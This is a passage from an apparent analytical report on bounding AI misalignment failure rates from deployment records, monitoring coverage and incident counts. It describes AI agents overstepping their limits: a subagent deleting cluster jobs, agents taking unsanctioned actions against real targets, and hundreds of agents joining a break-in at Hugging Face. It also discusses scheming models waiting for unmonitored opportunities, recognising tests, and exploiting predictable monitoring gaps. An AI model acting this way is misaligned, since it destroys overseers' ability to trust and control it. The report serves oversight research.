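true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this is (0.00014 − 0.0001) ÷ (0.8 − 0.0001), or 5 in 100,000. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 1.4 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, all 14 flags could be false and the record might contain no opportunities.

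Having people read the 14 flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms is more reliable. The count then needs correcting only for missed cases, so four confirmed cases divided by a detection rate of 0.8 gives an estimate of five. The developer can measure the detection rate by planting known opportunities among the transcripts, although planted ones may be easier to spot than real ones.

A developer that cannot measure how many opportunities it missed could leave them out of the count. The upper bound on the propensity would then be higher than necessary, which is an error on the cautious side. False alarms have the opposite effect and make a record look stronger than it is. In a forecast, however, undercounting is not cautious, because missing opportunities in the planned use makes the expected number of failures too low.

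### From five transcripts to an upper bound

The earlier example of a move from chat to agents assumed that 5 in every 100,000 conversations offered an opportunity. Suppose instead that the developer has labelled 100,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its 10 million clean conversations, and that five opportunities remain after corrections. The best estimate for all 10 million conversations is then 500 opportunities.

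An estimate scaled up from only five cases is imprecise. Assuming a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 1.62 to 11.67 cases per 100,000. The record could therefore contain between about 160 and about 1,170 opportunities. The upper bound on g would be 1.9% at the low count and 0.26% at the high count. For 1,000 opportunities in the planned agent runs, the forecast limit of 6 expected failures could be anywhere from 2.6 to 19.

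The 1.9% bound holds with at least 92.5% confidence, rather than the usual 95%, because the sample may have overstated the number of opportunities (a 2.5% chance) or the clean record may have been lucky (5%). Allowing 2.5% for each would restore 95% confidence and raise the bound to about 2.3%.

The same record supports a bound of 0.3 incidents per million conversations. The best estimate per opportunity, 0.6%, is 20,000 times as large because only one conversation in 20,000 offered an opportunity to misbehave. A developer could truthfully publish either number, but only the 0.6% figure helps predict how the model would act when given such an opportunity.

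Narrowing the range by random sampling takes a lot of labelling. To estimate the number of opportunities to within about 20%, the developer would need to find nearly 100 of them, which means labelling about 1.9 million transcripts. The developer can reduce this work by sampling where opportunities are likely. Suppose a simple search picks out the 100,000 conversations in which the model had access to important code, and labelling a random 10,000 of these yields 40 opportunities. That implies about 400 opportunities in the searched group, and at least 286 at the lower end of the 95% interval. The cautious upper bound on g is then 1.05% instead of 1.9%, with a tenth of the labelling. Any opportunities outside the group could only lower this bound, so it is safe to ignore them.

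Williams and colleagues suggest a related approach for future versions of their deployment simulation. They would choose conversations in which misalignment is more likely and then correct for the resulting bias, hoping to catch failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample.

### What if the model sees the situation differently?

The count reflects what an analyst regards as an opportunity, but a model can act only on what it notices. If it noticed half of the 500 opportunities, the record would contain 250 real tests of its propensity, and the upper bound would double to 1.2%. With n as the share of opportunities that the model notices, the failure rate becomes

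p = o × n × g,

where g is now the chance that it takes an opportunity it has noticed.

Counting opportunities that a model overlooks makes little difference to forecasts about the same model in similar work, since a model that overlooks half its chances this year will probably overlook half next year. It matters more for forecasts about the model's successor, because a sharper model that noticed every opportunity would fail twice as often, even if its propensity to misbehave when it noticed one were the same.

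Reasoning text can provide some evidence of what a model noticed. If the model writes that a password is visible and then carries on with its task, it clearly saw an opportunity and declined it. Reasoning text that doesn't mention the password is harder to interpret. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any frontier model's reasoning text gives a complete account of how it reasons. More narrowly, it claims that Opus 4.6 probably cannot do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a subject without writing about it. If so, an elaborate plan would appear in the text, but the model might notice a password without mentioning it.

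An analyst may also miss opportunities that a model can find. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills make it better at working around restrictions, so it may find a way into a system its developers believed was closed. The past record would then contain more opportunities than anyone counted, which makes the bound on g cautious. But the next deployment would also contain more opportunities than expected, so forecasts for it could be much too low.

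### Could a model wait for a better opportunity?

A patient model might pass up 500 mediocre opportunities because it expected an excellent one later. The record would then reflect its patience and provide almost no evidence of how it would behave when the excellent opportunity arrived. Anthropic replies that the models in question have limited covert capabilities, meaning they are not good enough at evading oversight to keep up such a strategy for months.

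A model usually starts each conversation afresh, so waiting for a chance to misbehave would require it to work out every time that it has a hidden aim and that this is not the moment to act. Anthropic considers Opus 4.6 too weak at reasoning without visible text to "frequently and consistently rederive a complex plan for sabotage" undetected. In a test of mathematics without written reasoning, the model had a 50% chance of solving problems that take people about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated the problem five times. Anthropic also sees mundane errors in testing, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, as indirect evidence that the model isn't reliable enough to keep a secret across large numbers of monitored interactions.

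If this is right, ordinary conversations regain some of their value as evidence. They offer no chance to commit sabotage, but a scheming model may give itself away in any of them. To have even odds of getting through 10 million conversations unnoticed, it could give itself away in no more than about 7 per 100 million. This assumes that the model thinks about its aims in ordinary conversations and that someone would notice the slip. The argument doesn't apply to a model whose hidden aim comes to mind only when a rare opportunity appears.

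Anthropic's direct tests of covert ability are less conclusive. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason and a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% of the time without reasoning. Anthropic concludes that a model with this level of skill and a genuine hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. That follows if the model tries repeatedly, since the chance of five successes in a row at 18% each is about 1 in 5,300 if the attempts are independent. But a model that waits for one excellent opportunity needs to succeed only once, and an 18% chance of catastrophe is not small.

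Another test, Subversion Strategy, addresses the objection more directly. It examines whether a model can misbehave so rarely that nothing shows up in testing but at least one failure occurs in a larger deployment. Anthropic had too little success getting Opus 4.6 to attempt the task properly, and says it has no confidence in the value of the results.

The February report also contains an argument that comes close to counting opportunities. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that fake good behaviour, the company would expect their behaviour to change after release, in situations where they were especially confident of having a good opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic saw no such change in Opus 4.5. This is the right kind of evidence, but its weight depends on how many such situations there were, which the report does not give. Anthropic says the observation alone does not rule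 out models that evade detection very consistently.

The reply also weakens as models improve. In its April report, Anthropic applies it to models up to the level of Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview is more capable. By August, Anthropic had made the limited covert capabilities of its models Claim 1 of its case. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, calls this the most important claim, because many of the later ones treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there was none. Claim 3.1, the argument from earlier models, is one of them. If Claim 1 were false, a longer clean record would not support those later claims, since a model that is good at hiding misbehaviour would also have a clean record.

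### Bad behaviour that coincides with a good opportunity

A model could also misbehave at the most harmful moment without having planned to wait for it. Anthropic discusses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and says the main danger arises when those contexts also happen to offer good opportunities for consequential actions. It expects such coincidences to be "rare, but possible".

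How often a trigger for malicious behaviour coincides with an opportunity to misbehave depends on whether the two are related. Suppose that something in one conversation in 10,000 makes a model malicious, and that 5 in 100,000 conversations offer an opportunity. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 200 million conversations, so a record of 10 million would probably contain no failures. But if the opportunity itself triggers the behaviour (perhaps the model sees an administrator's password), every opportunity leads to a failure, and the same record should contain about 500. A record with no failures is therefore overwhelming evidence against that extreme case, but almost no evidence against independent triggers.

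### Grading opportunities by quality

To account for the waiting model, an analyst might grade the 500 opportunities by how much the model could gain and how likely it was to be caught. Suppose they divide as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Grade | Clean opportunities | Upper bound from this grade alone | Upper bound using better grades too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: access, but close review | 440 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
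| Good: access and light review | 55 | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Excellent: access, no review, large gain | 5 | 45% | 45% |

The last column assumes that a model is at least as likely to take a better opportunity as a worse one. Declining an excellent opportunity is then some evidence that the model would also decline weak ones, so all 500 opportunities count towards the bound for weak ones. But weak opportunities don't count towards the bound for excellent ones, so another million of them would leave that bound at 45%. Bringing it below 1% would take about 300 excellent opportunities without a failure.

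Random sampling would rarely find opportunities of the top grade. If 10 million conversations contain five excellent opportunities, a sample of 100,000 has about a 5% chance of including any of them. The developer would have to search for them, for instance by examining every run in which an agent could change the company's own monitoring software.

Grading does not fully answer the objection, because a model may be waiting for a better opportunity than any it has had so far. But it does show which kinds of opportunity the record covers. If a new product would give agents a kind of access that no earlier model has had, the developer can see that the relevant row contains zero opportunities.

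### Opportunities for which misbehaviour?

The number of opportunities also depends on which threat the analyst is considering. One of Anthropic's pathways is a model copying itself to outside computers. To do this, the model would need to reach its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and send them past limits on outgoing data. In February, Anthropic also required a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights, so opportunities in ordinary work should be very rare. Another pathway is deliberately doing mediocre work on safety research, which a model could do in any safety research task. The same month of use could therefore include 50,000 opportunities to do mediocre work on purpose and none for the model to copy itself.

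A single count of opportunities is therefore nearly meaningless, and a developer should give a separate count for each threat. Even then, the counts will leave out threats that nobody has thought of. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* similarly criticizes Anthropic's list of eight pathways. Its author is not satisfied by the argument that the list covers the important risks, and takes that argument to be essentially that the company tried its best to think of them.

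A loose definition of an opportunity can also make a model look safer. If the developer counted any session in which the model could run commands as an opportunity for sabotage, the count might rise from 500 to 200,000, and the upper bound would fall from 0.6% to 0.0015% without anyone learning more about the model. Publishing the labelling instructions with some borderline examples would let outsiders see how strict the definition was.

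Counting conversations or tool calls avoids arguments over definitions, but only by assuming that every unit is equally relevant to every threat. An explicit count of opportunities can at least be revised. If someone thinks of a new threat next year, the developer can relabel the stored transcripts and recount the opportunities.

### Do staged opportunities count?

Real opportunities are scarce, so developers create artificial ones, often called honeypots. For example, Anthropic had models act as monitors and gave them the chance to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of the same model. It saw nothing concerning in these small tests. A developer could stage thousands of such situations in a day and make them as tempting as it liked.

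Models sometimes misbehave when given the opportunity in tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later outcomes in simulated high-stakes settings. These failures show that the behaviour is possible and help researchers find its causes. They don't show how often it happens in real use, because researchers choose the scenarios and how often each one appears.

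When a model doesn't misbehave in a staged test, the result is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised the test. To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could do so, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model a full trajectory and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also checked how often the original model mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning, and how often it considered the oversight process more generally, which they call metagaming.

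| Source of the trajectory | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (a public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Across all the traditional evaluations in the study, the detector classed between 98.9% and 100% of trajectories as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

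Suppose a model behaved well in 10,000 staged opportunities that were as recognisable as the scheming tests. If every opportunity counts, the upper bound on the model's propensity to misbehave is 0.03%. Discarding only the 26.8% in which its reasoning mentioned an evaluation leaves 7,320 and raises the bound to 0.04%. But if a misaligned model would behave well whenever it could have recognised a test, only about one opportunity remains, and the bound is 95%.

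The true figure is probably between 0.04% and 95%, a range too wide to be of much use. The detector had an easier task than the model under test, because it saw the whole trajectory and had been asked to look for signs of a test. A model that can recognise a test when asked may also not suspect one unprompted, or act on the suspicion. Anthropic found that reasoning about tests had a moderate effect on Opus 4.6's behaviour, mainly on its willingness to help with misuse. Until someone can measure the effect on sabotage, developers should report staged and real opportunities separately.

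More realistic staging would narrow the gap. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic based some scenarios on real high-stakes work inside the company, though mostly using paragraph-long descriptions. It also ran most of its important tests with and without a technique for suppressing the model's internal signals associated with being tested.

Deployment simulation suggests another way, since the detector found simulated conversations no more suspicious than real ones. A developer could take the 500 conversations that offered a real opportunity to misbehave, cut each one off just before the model could have acted, and let a new model continue. Twenty continuations of each would give 10,000 responses. These could show how consistently the new model behaves in those 500 situations, but would reveal little about its behavior in others. With agents, a mistake in the simulated results of their commands could also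 reveal that they are being tested.

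## Which use was observed, and what counts as one failure?

Researchers who stage an opportunity for a model to misbehave normally read what it did, but nobody checks most ordinary use this way. An unchecked conversation looks clean whether or not the model misbehaved, so it is not evidence that the model behaved well. A record of use without failures should therefore count only use in which someone would have noticed a failure.

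### Observed exposure

That part of the total is the observed exposure. One can estimate it as

observed exposure = total exposure × s × d,

where s is the share of use that a monitor checks, and d is the chance that the monitor, together with any human review, notices a failure in the use it checks.

Suppose a model has had 10 million conversations, and a monitor checks 10% of them and catches half of the failures in the ones it checks. The observed exposure is 10 million × 0.1 × 0.5 = 500,000 conversations. If the developer has noticed no failures, the zero-failure bound is 3 / 500,000, or 6 per million. Dividing 3 by all 10 million conversations would give 0.3 per million, which is 20 times too low.

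With N conversations in total, the bound on the failure rate p is

p ≈ 3/(N × s × d).

At 6 failures per million, the 10 million conversations would have contained about 60 failures, and the developer would still have had a 5% chance of noticing none of them.

The developer usually chooses the share s, but d has to be estimated and often depends on several stages. If a monitor flags 90% of failures, a filter keeps 40% of those flags and a reviewer recognises 80% of what remains, d is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29%. A monitor that flagged every failure would raise d only to 32%, because the filter would still discard 60% of the flags.

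The formula also assumes that failures are as common in unchecked use as in checked use. If a developer monitors coding but not correspondence, multiplying by s provides no evidence about how often failures occur in correspondence.

### What did Anthropic monitor?

Anthropic's February report describes a monitor for staff use of Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. A small minority had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that needed stronger privacy protection.

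The actual coverage was higher than 10%, because the monitor also read the earlier actions in a run whenever it checked one. If it picked actions independently at random, the chance that it saw a particular action was

1 − 0.9^m,

where m is the number of actions from that one to the end of the run, including itself. The monitor would see the last action 10% of the time and the tenth from last 65% of the time. In a run of 20 actions, it would see 60% of the actions on average, and it would check at least one action in 88% of such runs. The same sampling could therefore count as 10%, 60% or 88% coverage. An agent that did something harmful at the very end of its work would have the best chance of escaping notice.

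The chance of noticing a failure, d, is harder to establish. In Anthropic's largest test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, but the company had not tested the filter that then discards common kinds of false alarm. Another model summarised the remaining transcripts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 of the roughly 10,000 weekly alerts. The chance that a person saw and recognised a real attack could therefore have been well below 91%. METR (2025) had earlier warned that the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 might be overconfident about how reliable the monitoring was.

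Employees can also notice failures, since Claude Code usually asks for approval before running an unfamiliar command. Anthropic considers this check weak because almost none of the commands are malicious, so people stop reading them carefully. A long record without failures can make a person less likely to notice the first one.

By August, Anthropic had divided its internal traffic into categories with very different coverage. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the report's security content, lists the shares below. The last column is calculated from those shares, assuming that the monitor never misses a failure.

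| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked | Observed exposure per million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with written reasoning, from common agent software | Response only | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Responses with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% | 50,000 |
| Potentially consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% | 250,000 |
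| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| All other traffic | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently | about 200 |

A million clean responses in the 0.2% category support a bound of only one failure in about 670. Pooling the categories can hide how weak the evidence is for this one. Suppose a clean record contains 1 million responses from the 25% category and 9 million from the 0.2% category. The observed exposure is 250,000 + 18,000 = 268,000 responses, and 93% of it comes from the 25% category, which is only a tenth of the use. The pooled bound is about 11 failures per million responses, but the 9 million responses from the 0.2% category alone support a bound of only 167 per million.

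According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating took place in the 0.2% category. This presumably refers to the company's own evaluations, not to outside organisations' tests. If an incident involved 200 requests and the monitor sampled each one independently at a rate of 0.2%, it had a 33% chance of checking at least one. It would then also have had to identify the problem from the requests it checked.

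thezvi reports that the later stages of the August system cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true positives. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week, up from about 20 transcripts in February. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. If the category with 0.2% coverage now had 25% coverage, each million responses in it would provide 125 times as much observed exposure.

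### Gaps that a model could predict

Anthropic admits that its August monitoring missed some agent use in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there were simple ways to disable it. This undermines the assumption that failures are equally common in checked and unchecked use. If the two rates differ, the overall failure rate is

s × (rate in checked use) + (1 − s) × (rate in unchecked use),

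and a clean record limits only the first rate. A model that misbehaved only where it expected no monitor could have a high overall failure rate and a spotless record.

There is some evidence that current models don't know about the gaps. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's most important weaknesses, neither mentioned the gaps. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi first found that comparison reassuring, then changed his mind.

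He proposes giving every output a small, random chance of review, however harmless it looks. If a developer checked a random 0.1% of 10 million conversations and would recognise every failure, the observed exposure would be only 10,000 conversations. The bound of 0.03% would be weak, but it would cover all 10 million, because the model could not predict which ones the developer would check. thezvi objects for the same reason to Anthropic's practice of excluding steps without tool calls. The company reasons that such steps can't be dangerous, but a model could use them to make plans or persuade a user.

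### Failures that people report

Anthropic's February report lists no monitor aimed at sabotage for external customers' use. Anthropic relies on people to report strange behaviour through the thumbs-down button, email or social media, and on outside researchers who study the models. It expects that affected users would alert it to a "significant fraction" of highly consequential incidents.

Under this arrangement, users observe every conversation, so s is effectively 1, but d may be tiny. If users notice 10% of failures and report 5% of those they notice, d is 0.5%, even if Anthropic recognises every report. A hundred million conversations would then provide an observed exposure of 500,000, no more than the 10 million conversations in the first example provided.

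The chance of notice also depends heavily on the kind of failure. A customer will probably see that an agent has deleted a folder, but may never learn that it quietly weakened an experiment. The same 100 million conversations can therefore be strong evidence about deletions but very weak evidence about sabotage. A developer needs a separate estimate of d for each kind of failure.

An incident inside Anthropic shows how uneven detection can be. According to rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log or automatically monitor that employee's AI use. The agent started several subagents, and one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. If the subagent had copied a file instead, the same hours of use would probably have been counted as free of failures.

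The unit that a monitor examines also affects d. Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. A monitor that judged each request separately might have missed these attacks even if it checked every request. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, although some customers have arrangements under which it keeps none.

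### Eleven months without a filter

Stored transcripts also let a developer examine use that it did not observe at the time. This mattered for the largest lapse in the August report. Anthropic has classifiers that block responses that might help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. That averages around 400,000 exchanges a day, and about 2,660 per person over the whole period.

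The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of anything they would have flagged, so no reviewer received an alert. Exposure grew for eleven months, while the exposure observed through these safeguards stayed at zero. Anthropic published its February report during this period and rated the relevant risk "very low". The company now says it did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk in that report, and it has revised the rating to "low".

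Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' messages in its retained transcripts for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models' limits. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had potentially dual uses.

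The zero-failure bound is about 2.3 cases per 100 million exchanges if Sonnet 5 would have flagged every serious case, and about 4.5 if it would have flagged only half. But Anthropic argues that meaningful help with a weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks, which makes a person a better unit than an exchange. The bound is then 6 per 100,000 people if the search missed nothing and 12 if it missed half. These bounds describe the contractors who happened to be working in those months, and would not hold for someone who took the job to misuse the model.

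The search was reassuring about misuse, but the safeguard had still lapsed. Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

### Counting actions or runs

This lapse is one failure if we count lapses, since one setting caused it, but 133 million if we count exchanges without the expected filter. The number of lapses could be divided by the number of safeguards that Anthropic operates, and the number of affected exchanges by its total exchanges. Dividing one lapse by total exchanges would give a meaninglessly small rate.

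The failure count has to match the unit of exposure. The usual zero-failure bound treats each unit as either clean or failed, so if the unit is a run, a run with five bad actions counts as one failure.

According to rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models in late July 2026, after removing the normal safeguards and deliberately allowing internet access. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, spread across 10 of the runs.

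| What is counted | Number | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 10 | 8.2% of runs | 4% to 15% |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 | 0.16 per run | 0.09 to 0.24 per run |

An estimated 8.2% of runs go wrong under these conditions, and someone would have to investigate an average of 0.16 actions per run. The runs that went wrong contained an average of 1.9 such actions each.

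The narrower interval for actions is misleading because it assumes that the 19 actions occurred independently. They came from only 10 runs, and an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action may be more likely to take another. To calculate an interval for actions, researchers should treat each run as one observation and account for how much the number of actions varies between runs.

The two counts can rank models differently. Suppose another model went through the same 122 runs, and 5 went wrong, containing 25 actions in total. Its failure rate per run would be half as high, but it would have taken about a third more actions. The rate per run is a better measure of how readily a model starts misbehaving, and the number of actions is a better measure of how much it does before it stops.

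Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with its cybersecurity filters disabled, took 2. How much the models' rates differ depends on how many runs each had. If Mythos 5 had 102 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 12, both averaged one action for every six runs. If they had equal numbers of runs, Mythos 5 averaged 8.5 times as many actions per run.

### When hundreds of agents take part

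Counting becomes harder when agents influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. An analyst could count this as one incident or as about 700 failures.

By agent, the failure rate is about 58%. It would be a mistake to treat this as the result of 1,200 independent trials, because the agents exchanged messages and took part in the same evaluation. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that a group of m related ones is worth:

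effective number = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation between members of the group. At r = 0, the 1,200 agents would count as 1,200 trials. At r = 0.01 they would count as about 92, and at r = 0.5 as only two.

The same correction applies when no failures are observed. If 1,200 agents had worked together without a failure, the bound would be 0.25% per agent under full independence and about 3% at a correlation of 0.01. If each agent's behaviour depended entirely on the others', all 1,200 would count as one trial, and the result would rule out almost no failure rates. OpenAI's clean record for its internal coding agents is weaker evidence for the same reason wherever several of the runs belonged to one joint task.

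The developer also chooses the number of agents. If OpenAI had run the evaluation with 120 agents and the same share had joined, there would have been 70 failures instead of 700, but still one incident. An estimate of how often such evaluations lead to an attack should use one as the numerator and the number of comparable evaluations as the exposure. The 700 failures are informative about how widely misbehaviour spreads once it starts, but the other 500 agents count as having declined only if they knew of the attack and could have joined it.

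Whether an incident counts as a failure can also depend on intent. Anthropic's assessment of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, and thezvi argues that this leaves out much of what went wrong at OpenAI, where he saw mostly incidental harm. Anthropic believes that the subagent that deleted jobs there meant to delete only its own. If so, the incident belongs in a count of harmful actions but not in a count of deliberate misbehaviour. Anthropic has no monitoring record to confirm what the subagent intended, which makes the failure count less reliable as well as the measure of exposure.

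### Why can't an incident database show a rising failure rate?

Incident databases collect reports of things that have gone wrong with AI systems, usually from the news. They record events without the amount of use in which those events occurred. The number of events in a database is roughly

use × failure rate × share of failures that people notice and report.

A count of reported failures can rise because use grows, because the failure rate rises, or because people become more likely to report failures. If the count triples while use grows by a factor of 2.5 and people become 1.5 times as likely to report a failure, the failure rate has fallen by a fifth.

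An official count from 2026 has the same limitation, although it concerns misuse by people rather than failures by a model. Between January and June, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse. If it had made 10,000 in the previous six months and use of its services had since doubled, the number of reports would have risen by about half, but the number per unit of use would have fallen by about a quarter.

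The number of reports also depends on how material is detected. Of the 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from matching files against known material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that can identify material nobody had catalogued. If Anthropic improved that classifier, it would produce more reports even if users' behavior stayed the same. The total is useful for planning how many people should handle the reports, but it can't show whether misuse is becoming more common.

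In databases that draw on the news, it is also hard to decide what one entry represents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One of its entries, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about the publication of the August risk report. It mentions an unreleased model, recent cyber incidents and the risks of automated research. Depending on the definition of a failure, this one entry could represent none or several. The OECD states that the monitor's information does not represent its official views.

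The date of an entry can also mislead. Anthropic first deployed models with the biological-weapons filters in May 2025. The contractor platforms lacked the filters until April 2026, and the public learned of this only in August 2026. Anthropic searched its old evaluations for internet access only after the events at OpenAI, and such a search can produce many disclosures in one month even if the failures happened over several months. A chart of entries by publication date would show a sudden rise partly because people had looked harder.

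Databases are still useful for learning what can go wrong and how. They may also reveal a change in the mix of failures if people report the different kinds equally well. METR's 2025 review recommended changes to how Anthropic tracks incidents. A developer that logged the amount of use alongside each incident could calculate a failure rate that no outside database can supply. It would also need to record how much of that use it had monitored. Without that record, extra failures found through better monitoring would look like worse behaviour.

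## Why do tiny failure rates still mean many failures?

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on the amount of future use, because a rate of one failure per million messages means many more failures for a service with a billion customers than for one with a thousand.

### Two formulas

Let p be the failure rate per unit and N the number of units of future use. The expected number of failures is

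N × p.

If the units are independent, the chance of at least one failure is, as with turns in a conversation,

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. Both results therefore depend only on the product Np.

| Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of failures, Np, and the chance of at least one failure are nearly equal when Np is well below 1, but the gap grows as Np approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1 million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That would average one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day would be 63%, so about 134 days a year would pass without any. A footnote mistakenly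 treats the two quantities as equal in this example.

The expected number of failures is more dependable than the chance of at least one failure, because only the expected number remains correct when failures cluster. If a faulty update caused 10,000 failures on one day in a hundred and none on the others, the average would be 100 failures a day, but 99% of days would have none.

### How much use is there?

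Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product, reports 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months earlier. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* dates the 1.2 billion to late September 2026. OpenAI's message totals are older. The most often repeated is 2.5 billion a day, from July 2025, which Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* compares with 1 billion in December 2024. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report on the company's August 2025 announcement that it was reaching 700 million weekly users, gives a slightly later total of more than 3 billion messages a day.

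Those August figures come to about 30 messages per user per week. If that average has held, 1.2 billion users now send about 5 billion messages a day. The average may have risen, since OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Or it may have fallen, because 200 million people joined in two months and new users send fewer messages.

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google allows a rough check on the number of daily messages. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* notes that Google reported over 5 trillion searches a year in March 2025, but that OpenAI has not said which Google figure it used. If it used that one, ChatGPT searches the web about 2.7 billion times a day. OpenAI counts every question that leads to a web search, not every conversation that contains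 one, so users would send at least that many messages a day, and 5 billion looks plausible.

The table multiplies some failure rates by these volumes.

| Failure rate per message | At 2.5 billion a day | At 3 billion a day | At 5 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 75,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,500 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 250 | 300 | 500 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
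| 1 in 1 trillion | one in 400 days | one in 333 days | one in 200 days |

Williams and colleagues could have missed a new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 if its rate was below the one in the top row. At the 2025 volume, misbehaviour just below that rate could have occurred nearly 75,000 times a day. This figure is an upper limit on what their search could have missed, not an estimate of what happened. It also goes beyond the evidence by applying the rate to all of ChatGPT, since the study covered only the "Thinking" versions of the models.

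A total of 75,000 failures could also affect fewer than 75,000 people, because one person can account for several. For instance, if users sent an average of 30 messages a week, OpenAI's figures on signs of psychosis or mania would imply that each affected person sent about four messages with these signs a week.

Low failure rates can also produce many agent failures, even when the exposure counts are smaller. Anthropic's internal platform runs an estimated 720,000 agent-hours a day, so a failure that occurs once per million agent-hours would happen about every 33 hours. Anthropic's ceiling for concealed rule-breaking by early versions of Mythos Preview was 0.001% of "interactions", and a rate just under that would mean nearly 1,000 cases in 100 million interactions.

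### Why do tests miss these failures?

As with the deployment simulation, a test of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. At ten messages per conversation, 3 billion messages a day is 300 million conversations, so users would encounter that failure about 30 times on the first day. The developer would have needed to test 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

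*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. If a developer tests 1,000 queries and then receives 3 billion a day, any failure with a rate between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in a billion has at least a 95% chance of not appearing in the test and at least a 95% chance of occurring on the first day. This is true even if the test is a random sample of real use.

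A developer can partly avoid this problem by testing situations where failure is more likely. Williams and colleagues still regard traditional evaluations, which use deliberately difficult prompts, as crucial for rare and severe failures. Like staged opportunities, however, these evaluations don't measure how often a failure occurs in ordinary use.

### After a clean year, what about the next one?

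A deployment record is much larger than any test, but we also use it to predict a large amount of future use. By the zero-failure bound, n units without a failure are still compatible with up to 3 expected failures in the next n. At that limit, the chance of at least one failure would be 95%, so a year without failures doesn't rule out, by the usual standard, that a failure next year is almost certain.

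To rule it out, the record has to be much longer than the period it is meant to cover. Let m be the number of future units. For the chance of any failure among them to be at most 5% even at the upper bound, we need

1 − e^(−3m/n) ≤ 0.05,

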